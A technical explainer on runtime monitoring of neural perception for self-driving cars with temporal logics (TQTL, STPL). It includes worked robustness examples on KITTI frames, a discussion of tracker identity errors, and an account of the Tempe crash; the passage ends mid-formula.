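# Temporal Logic Runtime Monitoring of Neural Perception and Learned Controllers

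## What a runtime monitor checks in a system that perceives with neural networks

A runtime monitor is a program that reads a system's outputs while the system is running and reports whether a written requirement holds. Engineers write many of these requirements in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about how things change over time. Self-driving cars and mobile robots recognise their surroundings with neural networks, which learn from examples and sometimes get the scene wrong. A temporal logic formula can express a basic condition on the networks' outputs, for example that a cyclist in plain view should not vanish from one moment to the next.

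Neural perception is hard to monitor because a car on the road has no access to the ground truth (what is really in the scene), whereas a monitor for ordinary software can usually read the state it is checking. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four errors a detector can make on a single image: missing an object, reporting one that is not there, assigning the wrong class, or getting the size wrong. None of these errors is directly observable while driving, so a monitor has to rely on indirect evidence, such as a disagreement between two sensors, an object that appears to move in a physically impossible way, or outputs that are inconsistent over time.

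### From sensors to steering

*Architecture 1.0*, the design of the open-source driving stack Autoware, follows a common structure. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) feed a perception stage. There a detector, typically a neural network, marks the objects in each frame with a box, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. A tracker links the detections across frames, and in Autoware it also gives each object an ID and estimates its velocity. A predictor then works out where each object is likely to go. The planner uses these predictions, a map and the car's own position to compute a trajectory, and the controller turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

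A monitor can read data at several points in this chain. One convenient point is the message that Autoware passes from perception to planning. For each object, the message contains an identifier, a probability that the object exists, and a class label such as car, bicycle, pedestrian or unknown. A series of these messages forms an object stream, which is a sequence of frames that each contain a set of detected objects. A monitor can also read the raw images or the network's hidden layers earlier in the chain, or the planned trajectory or commands later in it.

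*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) compares the data sources a monitor can use. A monitor that reads only the network's inputs is independent of the network, so it has trouble predicting where that particular network will fail. Hidden layers hold rich information, but researchers have not agreed on which layer to read. The rest of the car acts on the network's outputs, but these contain less detail. A second sensor can reveal geometric mistakes but helps little with purely semantic ones.

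Some developers now merge the stages into fewer, larger networks, which affects which intermediate outputs a monitor can read. A pure end-to-end network maps pixels to steering without producing a list of objects. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a compromise, a single foundation model that trains end to end but still outputs explicit objects and road elements, partly so that the car can validate them as it drives. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that a separate onboard layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws. This is the company's account of its own product, and it gives no figures on how often the layer intervenes and does not present the checks as temporal logic. Autoware's *Architecture design* describes a similar plan for version 2.0, in which generators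 propose trajectories and a selector checks them, but the selector does not yet run in release 2.0.0.

### Traces, requirements and verdicts

A trace is the record of what the monitor reads, with one entry per time step. For a distance sensor, the trace is a sequence of numbers; for a perception system, it is the object stream. A requirement is a formula that is true or false of a trace, and the monitor's output is called a verdict. While the car is still driving, the trace is unfinished, so the verdict is often "undecided so far". A single reading of 5 m or less violates the requirement "the distance always stays above 5 m", but no finite number of good readings can confirm it. The monitor can confirm "the car eventually stops" as soon as the car stops, but can't refute it unless the formula includes a deadline.

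A false alarm occurs when the monitor reports a problem but the perception was correct. A missed error occurs when the perception was wrong but the monitor reports nothing. Both can happen even if the monitor evaluates its formula correctly, because the formula is only a proxy for correct perception. For example, a poorly written rule that cyclists must not vanish will cause a false alarm when a cyclist rides behind a parked van.

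Catching more of a detector's errors can mean raising many more false alarms. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a learned monitor that uses no logical formulas. It reads the hidden layers of a lidar detector over several frames and flags frames in which the detector has missed a road user in the corridor ahead. Yatbaz and colleagues tested it on 6,019 frames from the public driving dataset nuScenes, 918 of which contained such a miss. When set to catch half of the frames with misses, the monitor also flagged 24% of the others. When set to catch 95%, it flagged 76% of the others, or roughly 3,900 false alarms alongside 870 true ones. The detector's own confidence did worse than chance as a warning signal, probably because frames with errors tend to contain more objects and therefore a higher top score. Yatbaz and colleagues offer their monitor as a lightweight supervisory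 signal and do not claim that it could assure safety alone.

### Five temporal operators

Temporal logic formulas combine statements about a single time step with a few operators that link time steps. For a car approaching a cyclist from behind, one such statement is "the distance is over 5 m". Here, p and q stand for any such statements.

| Operator | True at the present step if | Driving example |
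|---|---|---|
| always p | p holds now and at every later step | The distance to the cyclist is always over 5 m. |
| eventually p | p holds now or at some later step | The car eventually passes the cyclist. |
| p until q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that | The car stays behind the cyclist until the oncoming lane is free. |
| next p | p holds at the following step | The detector reports the cyclist in the next frame too. |
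| previous p | p held at the preceding step | The detector reported the cyclist in the previous frame. |

The usual symbols are □ or G for "always" and ◇ or F for "eventually". The operators nest, and most useful requirements begin with "always", as in "always, if the car ahead brakes, then eventually this car slows down". Linear temporal logic, the basic version, counts steps. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, so "eventually" can become "within two seconds", and signal temporal logic applies the same operators to real-valued measurements such as speed.

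A monitor must wait one frame to evaluate a formula with "next", but it needs only a little memory to evaluate one with "previous". An engineer can often rewrite one as the other. For example, "if the detector reports a cyclist now, it reports one in the next frame" becomes "if the detector reported a cyclist in the previous frame, it reports one now". Both versions treat the scene as if it had only one cyclist. A street with many cyclists requires object quantifiers, such as "for every object in this frame".

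### Robustness

Robustness is a number that shows by how much a trace satisfies or violates a formula, which a yes-or-no verdict does not. It is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if the trace violates it. For "distance over 5 m", robustness is the distance in meters minus 5. For "always", it is the smallest value over all the steps, because a single violation makes the formula false. For "eventually", it is the largest.

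Suppose the requirement is "distance always over 5 m" and the readings are 8, 6 and 4 m. The margins are 3, 1 and −1 m, and the smallest is −1, so the trace violates the requirement by one metre. "Distance eventually over 5 m" has a robustness of 3 on the same readings, which is the largest margin. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" flips the sign. For "p until q", the monitor takes the smaller of q's value at each step and p's lowest value before that step, then keeps the largest result.

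In the example, robustness had already fallen to 1 after two readings, so a monitor could have warned before the violation. But robustness depends only on the worst step, so readings of 4, 4 and 4 m also give −1. A class label has no natural margin, because it either matches or does not. Any error in the inputs also carries over into the result. If the detector places the cyclist 3 m too far away, a measured distance of 6 m gives +1 when the true value is −2.

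### What frame-by-frame accuracy leaves out

Benchmarks for object detectors mostly score individual images against human labels and average the results. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Tung, Goel and colleagues, 2022) shows that this average can hide inconsistency between frames. If two nearly identical video frames contain the same two people, a detector that finds the same person in both frames scores 50%, and so does one that finds only one person in the first frame and only the other in the second. Reporting the spread of scores across frames does not distinguish the two detectors either, because each finds one person per frame.

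Their alternative is to take the objects present in both of two neighbouring frames and compute the share that the detector either found in both or missed in both. The first detector scores 100% on this measure and the second 0%. On a set of tracking videos, detectors of that period scored between 83.2% and 97.1%. A detector that finds nothing also scores 100%, which suggests that any check of this kind will have trouble with errors that stay consistent over time.

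A tracker can turn a brief detection failure into a longer gap in its output. *Albireo* (2026), which presents a system for detecting objects in video on small devices, uses the term "detector flicker" for a visible object that briefly drops below the confidence threshold because of blur, lighting or partial occlusion. A strict tracker may delete the object at the first missed frame, create it again as a tentative object when the detector recovers, and withhold it until several more detections confirm it. Albireo keeps a confirmed object for at most two missed frames in a row. With limits of five or eight, old boxes lingered and accuracy fell.

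A detector can also change an object's class from one frame to the next. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) ran a detector on a sequence from the driving dataset KITTI, and it relabeled a cyclist as a pedestrian by the third frame, less than a tenth of a second after the start. To rule this out, they propose requiring that a new object receive a class within one second and keep it until the object disappears. If that is too strict, an engineer can relax it, for example by requiring the right class in four frames out of five.

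How much flicker matters on the road is hard to determine, but still-image scores do overstate how well some systems perform. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, found that traffic-sign models lost 20 to 30 percentage points on a standard detection score when run on continuous video. Flicker is one of several causes. Mishra and colleagues added a stabiliser that votes over the last five classifications of each sign and locks the label once the evidence is strong, which raised classification accuracy by 10.58 points over frame-by-frame labelling. The stabiliser also complicates the choice of where to monitor, because a monitor placed after it will detect few label changes, even when the locked label is wrong, while one placed before it will raise alarms over flicker that never reaches the planner.

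### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had perceived her.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
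| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified the person as a pedestrian. It also discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's class changed, so it repeatedly treated a person walking steadily across the road as stationary. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

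Hekmatnejad and colleagues cite this crash as a motive for their proposed requirement, which the system would have violated no later than 4.2 seconds before impact, when the car was still about 80 m away and had time to brake. The change of class a second earlier might not have counted as a violation, since the system treated the lidar's detection as a new object. But this is hindsight, and it leaves open what the car should do when such an alarm is raised. Uber's engineers had already faced that problem. Because they were concerned about false alarms, the system held back braking for one second after it recognised an emergency, and in Tempe that second ran from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. A monitor that raised an alarm at every change of class would probably have led to a similar delay.

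Besides the flicker, the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so a steady but wrong "bicycle" label might also have misled the planner. The NTSB also faulted the safety operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, and Uber's safety culture. Uber's setup had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

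### Monitoring, testing and proof

The same formula can also be checked on a recording, where the whole trace is available, the check need not run in real time, and human labels may supply the ground truth. Hekmatnejad and colleagues work this way, and found inconsistencies when they checked the labels of public datasets. Recordings are seriously limited as a test of driving because the other traffic does not react to the car. Waymo therefore relies on closed-loop simulation, where the traffic does react. Ferreira and colleagues cite an experiment in which simulation exposed safety violations that offline tests had missed.

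Proof before deployment aims to guarantee a property for every input in a stated set. For perception, even stating that set is hard. Nobody has a formula that picks out the images with a pedestrian in them from all possible camera images, which is a large part of why engineers train networks on examples. A runtime monitor has a narrower task. It checks only the current execution trace, against only those properties that somebody has managed to write down. Cheng and colleagues treat it as an addition to testing and verification.

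The monitor also has to be quick. At ten frames per second, a monitor that waits for three bad frames in a row raises its alarm 0.2 seconds after the first, by which time a car at 45 mph has covered another 4 m. The system then has to respond, but Ferreira and colleagues find that most studies of monitors don't go beyond raising the alarm. Handing control to a human is dangerous when there is little time, and an emergency stop may be unsafe on a motorway. Switching to a simpler controller may not help, because that controller also needs to know where the pedestrians are and would normally depend on the same perception that the monitor has just flagged.

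## Temporal formulas over a changing set of detected objects

A signal temporal logic formula refers to a fixed list of signals. For a single cyclist, the list could hold the distance, class and confidence at each time step. But when a camera films a busy street, the number of entries changes from one frame to the next, because people walk into view, cars drive out of it, and the detector misses some objects and reports others that are not there.

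In *PerceMon*, Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) present a tool for monitoring perception outputs as they arrive. They point out that signals assigned to individual objects can cover only a fixed number of objects per frame. For example, an engineer could reserve ten slots per frame, each with its own class, confidence and position signals, and join ten copies of a rule with "and". An eleventh object would then go unchecked, and in a frame with three objects the formula would have to skip seven dummy entries. The researchers also note that signal temporal logic cannot compare objects in different frames, such as the detection confidence for a cyclist now and for the same cyclist a second ago.

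Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) addresses both problems by adding object quantifiers and a freeze quantifier to temporal logic. Hekmatnejad and colleagues credit Adel Dokhanchi and co-workers with developing it in 2018. The patent application *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fainekos, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2020) gives the full definition.

### The object stream

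TQTL formulas describe an object stream, in which every object has an identifier, a class, a confidence and a box. To read the stream, a monitor needs to list the identifiers in a frame, look up an attribute of one object in one frame, and look up the time of a frame.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues work through their examples on the KITTI sequence with the relabelled cyclist. The sequence has six frames, which they assume are 0.04 seconds apart, and the detector is SqueezeDet.

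| Frame | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 | Object 4 | Object 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Car 0.88 | Cyclist 0.75 | Pedestrian 0.63 | Pedestrian 0.64 | – |
| 1 | Car 0.88 | Cyclist 0.57 | Pedestrian 0.64 | – | – |
| 2 | Car 0.89 | Pedestrian 0.65 | Pedestrian 0.64 | – | – |
| 3 | Car 0.92 | Cyclist 0.59 | Pedestrian 0.72 | Car 0.58 | Pedestrian 0.76 |
| 4 | Car 0.91 | Pedestrian 0.80 | – | – | – |
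| 5 | Car 0.92 | Cyclist 0.62 | Pedestrian 0.68 | – | – |

The number of objects varies between two and five. The monitor gets "cyclist" and 0.57 when it looks up object 2 in frame 1, but it gets nothing for object 4 in the same frame, so the logic needs a convention for absent objects.

### The syntax and semantics of TQTL

The smallest parts of a TQTL formula are predicates, which compare an object's attribute with a constant. C(x, id) stands for the class of object id in frame x, and P(x, id) for its confidence. A formula evaluates to a robustness number, as in signal temporal logic.

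| Formula | Value |
|---|---|
| C(x, id) = cyclist | +∞ if object id is in frame x and is a cyclist, otherwise −∞ |
| P(x, id) > 0.7 | The object's confidence in frame x minus 0.7, or −∞ if the object is absent |
| x ≤ y + n | +∞ if true, −∞ if false |
| not p | The value of p with its sign flipped |
| p or q | The larger of the two values |
| x. p | The value of p once the monitor has stored the current frame in x |
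| ∃id@x, p | The largest value of p over the objects in frame x |
| ∀id@x, p | The smallest value of p over the objects in frame x |

The last operator in the grammar is "until", and "and", "implies", "always" and "eventually" are defined from these parts. The stream satisfies a formula if the formula's value at frame 0 is above zero. Class labels have no margin, so their values are infinite.

The quantifier "some object" takes the maximum value over the objects in a frame and "every object" takes the minimum, as "eventually" and "always" do over time steps. The same formula therefore works however many objects are in the frame. For "some object in frame 0 is a pedestrian with a confidence over 0.6", the car and the cyclist each contribute −∞ and the two pedestrians contribute 0.03 and 0.04, so the value is 0.04. For "every object in frame 0 has a confidence over 0.6", the four margins are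 0.28, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.04, so the value is 0.03.

The order of quantifiers and temporal operators affects a formula's meaning. "Always, some object is a pedestrian" is true of the six frames because each contains at least one pedestrian. "Some object is always a pedestrian" is false because it requires a single object from frame 0 to be a pedestrian in all six frames. Object 3 comes closest, but it is missing from frame 4.

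The same distinction arises when people search driving recordings for patterns. *Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* (2024) describes a search language without object identities, on the grounds that a user looking for three consecutive frames with a car does not know any car's identifier in advance. Anderson, Hoxha and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Grounding of Large Language Models from Perception Streams*, added quantifiers to that language so that a user could also search for the same car in two frames. The grammar changed little, but they report that they had to redevelop the semantics and the matching algorithms completely.

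### Time limits and the freeze quantifier

The freeze quantifier, written "x." in front of a formula, stores the current time or frame number in x. It comes from an older logic, Timed Propositional Temporal Logic. If τ is the time when the monitor evaluates the inner part of the formula, then τ − x is the time elapsed since the monitor set x. An engineer can use this difference to rewrite the time-bounded operators of signal temporal logic.

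| Time-bounded operator | Rewritten with a freeze quantifier |
|---|---|
| eventually, between a and b seconds from now, p | x. eventually (a ≤ τ − x ≤ b and p) |
| always, between a and b seconds from now, p | x. always (a ≤ τ − x ≤ b implies p) |
| p until q, with q between a and b seconds from now | x. (p until (a ≤ τ − x ≤ b and q)) |

"Eventually" uses "and" to combine the time-window condition with p, because p must be true at some step inside the window. "Always" uses "implies" instead, so that steps outside the window can't make the formula false.

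Suppose the requirement is "within 0.1 seconds, some pedestrian has a confidence over 0.7". The monitor stores time 0 in x. Frames 0, 1 and 2 fall inside the window, and the highest pedestrian confidence in them is 0.65, so the value is −0.05. If the limit is 0.15 seconds, the window also includes frame 3, which has a pedestrian at 0.76, so the value rises to 0.06.

According to *An Efficient Algorithm for Monitoring Practical TPTL Specifications* (2016), every formula of metric temporal logic can be rewritten in this way, with a separate time variable for each interval, but the reverse does not hold. One stored time can govern a whole chain of events. "The detector reports a cyclist, then reports none, then reports one again, all within a second" needs a single limit, measured from the first report, on the last event of the chain:

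x. (cyclist and eventually (no cyclist and eventually (cyclist and τ − x ≤ 1)))

Storing a frame also lets a formula use an object's earlier attributes. For example, Hekmatnejad and colleagues formalise the requirement that an object's confidence should not fall by more than a tenth within two seconds, unless the frame rate drops below ten frames per second. Object 2 violates this requirement immediately, as its confidence falls from 0.75 to 0.57.

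### "An object keeps its class", frame by frame

Hekmatnejad and colleagues write their formulas in Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which extends TQTL with overlap and regions. In STPL, ∀id@x stores the current frame in x and ranges over its objects in a single step. The central part of their rule that an object must keep its class is:

always ∀id1@x, always ∀id2, ((at least one frame has passed since x, and id2 = id1) implies C(id1) = C(id2))

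The monitor reads the class of id1 in the stored frame x, because "@x" ties the object to that frame, and the class of id2 in whichever later frame it is checking. The rule's one-second limit for classifying a new object makes no difference here, because every object in the six frames already has a class.

| Frame stored in x | Class of object 2 in that frame | First later frame with another class | Result |
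|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cyclist | 2 | Violated |
| 1 | Cyclist | 2 | Violated |
| 2 | Pedestrian | 3 | Violated |
| 3 | Cyclist | 4 | Violated |
| 4 | Pedestrian | 5 | Violated |
| 5 | Cyclist | None | Satisfied |

A monitor that reads the frames as they arrive detects no violation for object 2 in frames 0 and 1. In frame 2 it detects one, so the whole stream violates the formula regardless of later frames. Allowing one wrong label in every five frames would not change this result, because object 2 is labeled a cyclist in only three of the first five.

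Objects 1 and 3 satisfy the rule. Object 4 does not, because it is a pedestrian in frame 0, is absent from frames 1 and 2, and reappears in frame 3 as a car.

### Accepting a nearby pedestrian label

Fainekos and colleagues use a stricter rule on confidence and a looser one on duration. If an object is a cyclist with a confidence over 0.7, it must still be a cyclist with a confidence over 0.6 in each of the next five frames:

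always x. ∀id1@x, ((C(x, id1) = cyclist and P(x, id1) > 0.7) implies always y. (x ≤ y ≤ x + 5 implies (C(y, id1) = cyclist and P(y, id1) > 0.6)))

When they checked this formula on a KITTI recording, it failed because the detector reported no cyclist in frames 84 and 85, though it did report a pedestrian in the same position. They argue that the requirement should allow a brief change from cyclist to pedestrian and back if the car's motion prediction can tolerate it. Their relaxed formula also accepts any pedestrian with a confidence over 0.6 whose box centre is less than 40 pixels from the cyclist's in frame x. The recording satisfies this relaxed formula.

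The six frames do not. Only object 2 in frame 0, with a confidence of 0.75, triggers the rule. For each frame, the monitor then computes one value for the cyclist condition and one for the best-placed pedestrian, and keeps the larger.

| Frame | Cyclist condition | Pedestrian condition | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.03 (8 pixels away) | 0.15 |
| 1 | −0.03 | −301 (341 pixels away) | −0.03 |
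| 2 | −∞ | 0.05 (37 pixels away) | 0.05 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0.12 (18 pixels away) | 0.12 |
| 4 | −∞ | 0.20 (23 pixels away) | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.08 (30 pixels away) | 0.08 |

The relaxed formula fails by 0.03 in frame 1, where the label is still "cyclist" but the confidence has dipped to 0.57 and there is no pedestrian label nearby. It holds in frames 2 and 4, where the label is "pedestrian". The stream would pass with a confidence threshold of 0.55 instead of 0.6. The distance limit is also tight. By frame 2, 0.08 seconds after the start, the box centre has moved 37 of the permitted 40 pixels, so the formula would fail for a faster cyclist even with a confident pedestrian label.

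These numbers are harder to interpret than a distance in metres. The pedestrian condition takes the smaller of a margin in pixels and a margin in confidence, so its value depends on the units. The strict formula's value on the six frames is −0.05, even though the cyclist condition reaches −∞ in two of them. Because "p implies q" means "not p, or q", the monitor flips the sign of the trigger's 0.05 margin and takes the larger of −0.05 and −∞. The result measures how close the rule came to not applying, and it would be the same if the cyclist had vanished for all five frames.

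### The assumption of one lasting identity

Every rule that follows an object over time depends on the object's identifier. Fainekos and colleagues say they must assume that each object has a unique identifier throughout the video. They matched the objects in their recordings by hand and left the reliability of automatic matching to further research. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also assigned the identifiers by hand and warn that some objects in the six frames are not tracked correctly.

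The left edge of object 3's box jumps 355 pixels in 0.04 seconds, from pixel 522 in frame 0 to pixel 877 in frame 1. In frame 0, the identifier belongs to a narrow pedestrian box, probably the rider, inside the cyclist's box. In frame 1, it belongs to a pedestrian further to the right, who was object 4 in frame 0. Both boxes are classified as pedestrians, so object 3 satisfies the rule about keeping its class despite the mix-up.

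Object 2 is a cyclist whose label really does change in frame 2. The box there is 213 pixels wide, close to the 206 pixels in frame 1. But in frame 4, object 2's box is only 107 pixels wide, which matches the rider's box in frame 3 (108 pixels). The detector had probably lost the cyclist, and the identifier passed to the rider's box. If so, the second change from cyclist to pedestrian that the monitor reports is a missed detection. Object 4's violation is also doubtful, because the detector reports a car and a pedestrian in almost the same place in frame 3, and the verdict depends on which of them is matched to the pedestrian from frame 0.

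On the road, a tracker assigns the identifiers, and its mistakes can cause both false alarms and missed errors. Balakrishnan and colleagues monitor a rule that a confident detection away from the image edges must already have existed in the previous frame. If the tracker gives a continuously visible cyclist a new identifier, the monitor raises an alarm even though the detector made no error. Conversely, if a tracker creates a new identifier whenever the class changes, the rule that an object must keep its class can never fail, however often the label changes. Uber's software in the Tempe crash was close to that design because it discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's class changed.

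Trackers differ widely in how often they confuse identities. cvlibs' *Object Tracking Evaluation 2012*, the public leaderboard for KITTI's tracking benchmark, counts identity switches among cars in 29 test sequences. The tracker UG3DMOT made 5 switches, while PNAS-MOT made 552. Yet PNAS-MOT has the better overall accuracy score, 90.42% against 88.10%, because that score also counts missed and false detections. An engineer who chose a tracker by this score could pick one much less suited to temporal formulas. *CAST*, a study of tracking metrics, argues that the standard scores may be poor tools for inspecting a tracker's failures. The KITTI leaderboard does not evaluate cyclists because the dataset has too few.

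A monitor cannot always detect from the tracker's output alone that the tracker has confused one object with another. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that a tracker may lock onto a different object and then appear to have recovered, according to measures of tracking quality that use no human labels.

### Matching by overlap and class

Some rules, such as "every frame contains a pedestrian", need no identities. For the others, Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest replacing identities with a test that treats two detections as the same object if their boxes overlap and their classes agree. This relies on a frame rate high enough for an object's box to overlap with its own box in the next frame. The formula also becomes more complex, because the monitor has to store the earlier frame to retrieve the old box.

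The substitute works for a rule about falling confidence. The cyclist in frame 0 overlaps with the cyclist in frame 1, so the monitor can compare their confidences, 0.75 and 0.57, without identifiers. The substitute cannot test whether an object keeps its class, because it only pairs detections of the same class.

Without the condition on class, the monitor would report a change of class between frames 0 and 1, even though the detector relabelled nobody, because the rider's pedestrian box in frame 0 overlaps with the cyclist's box in frame 1. Those two boxes share 48% of the area they jointly cover, whereas the cyclist's own boxes share 85% between frames 0 and 1 and 76% between frames 1 and 2. If the monitor required an overlap of at least 70%, it would ignore the rider's box and still catch the real relabelling in frame 2. That minimum fits these six frames but may not fit others, since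 boxes overlap less when objects move faster across the image or the camera takes fewer frames per second.

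## Adding position, overlap and occlusion to the formulas

A TQTL formula can compare the centres of two boxes, as the relaxed cyclist rule does, but it cannot refer to the area they share. It therefore cannot express that one object hides another, or that an object's box should overlap its own box from a moment earlier. Spatio-Temporal Quality Logic (STQL), from Mohammad Hekmatnejad's 2021 doctoral thesis, and the later STPL can both refer to shared area. Balakrishnan and colleagues built their monitoring tool for STQL, and the examples from Hekmatnejad and colleagues are in STPL.

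Both logics take their spatial part from S4u, an existing logic of regions. Other researchers had combined S4u with linear temporal logic and with signal temporal logic, but without object quantifiers. Another family of spatial logics works on a graph of locations and can express "somewhere within 50 metres". According to Hekmatnejad and colleagues, these logics cannot express whether an object overlaps with itself across two frames.

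### Boxes as sets of points

In STQL and STPL, a box is the set of all points inside it. For a camera, these points are pixels, and the largest possible set is the whole image. STPL also handles three-dimensional boxes, which suit lidar.

| Expression | Result |
|---|---|
| box(id) | The points in object id's box |
| complement of A | The points outside A |
| A ∩ B (intersection) | The points in both A and B |
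| A ∪ B (union) | The points in A, in B or in both |
| interior of A | The points of A except those on its edge |
| nonempty(A) | True if A contains at least one point |
| area(A) ≥ r × area(B) | True if A's area is at least r times B's |
| dist(id1, id2) < r | True if two chosen points, such as the box centres, are less than r apart |

The first five expressions produce regions and the last three produce true or false, so only the last three can be used as statements in a temporal formula. The papers call the "nonempty" operator "spatially exists".

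In frame 5 of the KITTI sequence, the cyclist's box runs from pixel 506 to 695 horizontally and from 104 to 368 vertically. The rider's pedestrian box runs from 552 to 669 horizontally and from 115 to 362 vertically. To find the intersection, the monitor takes the larger of the two left edges, the smaller of the two right edges, the larger of the two top edges and the smaller of the two bottom edges. The intersection is the entire pedestrian box.

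The pedestrian's box has an area of 117 × 247 = 28,899 pixels, and the cyclist's has 189 × 264 = 49,896. The overlap is 100% of the pedestrian's box but only 58% of the cyclist's, so a formula with an overlap threshold has to specify which box's area to divide by. The car's box ends at pixel 216, well to the left of the cyclist's, so those two boxes don't overlap.

The complement can express that one box lies inside another. The pedestrian's box is inside the cyclist's because its intersection with the complement of the cyclist's box is empty. Two boxes that only touch share points along an edge, so their intersection is not empty, but their interiors do not intersect. An engineer who wants to ignore such contact can use the interiors or set a minimum area for the intersection.

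### "Always" for statements and "always" for regions

STPL has an ordinary and a spatial version of each temporal operator. The ordinary version combines truth values across frames, and the spatial version combines regions across frames. The spatial "always" returns the points that a region covers in every frame, which is the intersection over time, and the spatial "eventually" returns the union over time.

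Suppose a pedestrian walks across the image, and the camera takes a frame every 0.4 seconds. The top and bottom of the pedestrian's bounding box stay the same.

| Time | Left edge | Right edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100 | 200 |
| 0.4 s | 150 | 250 |
| 0.8 s | 190 | 290 |
| 1.2 s | 240 | 340 |

"Always nonempty(box)" is true because the pedestrian has a box in all four frames. "Nonempty(spatial always box)" is false because the first box ends at pixel 200 and the last begins at pixel 240, so no point lies in all four boxes. With a time limit of one second, the spatial "always" covers only the first three frames, whose boxes share the strip from pixel 190 to 200, so the formula becomes true. The spatial "eventually" over all four frames gives the whole region from pixel 100 to 340.

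The spatial "next" returns a region as it will be in the following frame. The spatial "until", written "A until B", returns the points that B covers in some frame and that A covered in every frame before it.

These operators can shorten a formula considerably. To express that an object's box never moves or changes size, an engineer could store each frame, retrieve the object's box from every later frame, and require each box to lie inside the other. Hekmatnejad and colleagues show that it is enough to compare two areas:

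always ∀id, area(spatial always box(id)) = area(spatial eventually box(id))

The intersection and union of a box over time have the same area only if the box does not change. This formula expresses the requirement that other cars keep a fixed position and speed relative to the car with the camera. The six KITTI frames violate it because every object's box changes.

### An overlap check on the six frames

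An object's box should not jump across the image between two consecutive frames. One way to formalise this is to require that the new box cover at least 30% of the old one:

always ∀id1@x, next ∀id2, (id2 = id1 implies area(box(id1) ∩ box(id2)) ≥ 0.3 × area(box(id1)))

The monitor takes box(id1) from the stored frame x and box(id2) from the frame after it. The "next" operator has to be the weak version, which is true at the last frame of a recording, because otherwise that frame would always violate the rule. Balakrishnan and colleagues monitor a similar requirement with the same threshold, but they compare each frame with the previous one and divide by the newer box. They are concerned that a tracker may link the wrong detections if boxes are too far apart.

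Between frames 0 and 1, the overlaps are:

| Box in frame 0 | Box in frame 1 | Share of the old box that the new one covers |
|---|---|---|
| Object 1 (car) | Object 1 (car) | 93% |
| Object 2 (cyclist) | Object 2 (cyclist) | At least 85% |
| Object 3 (pedestrian) | Object 3 (pedestrian) | 0% |
| Object 4 (pedestrian) | Object 3 (pedestrian) | 82% |

Objects 1 and 2 satisfy the overlap rule. Object 3 violates it, so this rule detects the identifier mix-up missed by the rule that an object must keep its class. The last row compares two different identifiers and supports the earlier interpretation that object 4 became object 3.

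The overlap rule detects the jump, but does not show where the identifier came from. A second rule can check for renumbering directly, by requiring that no object take over the place of another object of the same class:

always ∀id1@x, next ∀id2, ((id2 ≠ id1 and C(id2) = C(id1)) implies area(box(id1) ∩ box(id2)) < 0.7 × area(box(id1)))

Between frames 0 and 1, only the pair in the last row violates this second rule. In a dense crowd, however, one pedestrian's box can easily cover most of the area where another's was, so the rule would raise false alarms.

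The same pedestrian's identifier seems to change again two frames later. Object 3's left edge is at pixel 911 in frame 2 and at 541 in frame 3, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues note that the pedestrian is labeled object 5 by then. Yet they use the earlier jump, between frames 0 and 1, as their example of an object shifting to the right, and attribute it to the camera moving faster than the pedestrian. A mix-up in the hand-assigned identifiers fits the overlaps much better. A formula that compares only left edges cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

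Hekmatnejad and colleagues also give a looser requirement for cars: a car's boxes should overlap by at least 10% over three frames. They present it as a test of whether the camera's frame rate is high enough, and report that the six frames satisfy it. A violation could therefore mean that the frame rate is too low, the object is moving fast or the identifier is wrong.

A fixed percentage is also stricter for narrow boxes. A box 200 pixels wide that stays the same size can move 140 pixels sideways and still cover 30% of its old position, while a distant pedestrian's 20-pixel-wide box can move only 14 pixels.

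### A confident object may vanish only behind another

Hekmatnejad and colleagues propose a rule against vanishing objects that makes exceptions for occlusion and for objects that leave the camera's view. If the detector is confident about an object, and the object is gone in the next frame without having been near the image border, then another object must have covered it. The outer structure of the formula is:

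always ∀id1@x, ((confident and away from border and next gone) implies covered)

The first three parts decide when the rule applies.

| Part | Definition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| confident | P(id1) > 0.8 | Ignores weak detections, which may never have been real objects |
| away from border | Each edge of box(id1) is more than a set distance from the image border | Ignores objects that are leaving the view |
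| gone | ∀id2, id2 ≠ id1 | True if no object in the frame has this identifier |

"Gone" comes after "next", so the monitor evaluates it in the following frame. Slightly simplified, the last part is:

covered = ∃id3, (id3 ≠ id1 and nonempty((box(id1) ∩ box(id3)) ∪ (box(id1) ∩ spatial next box(id3))))

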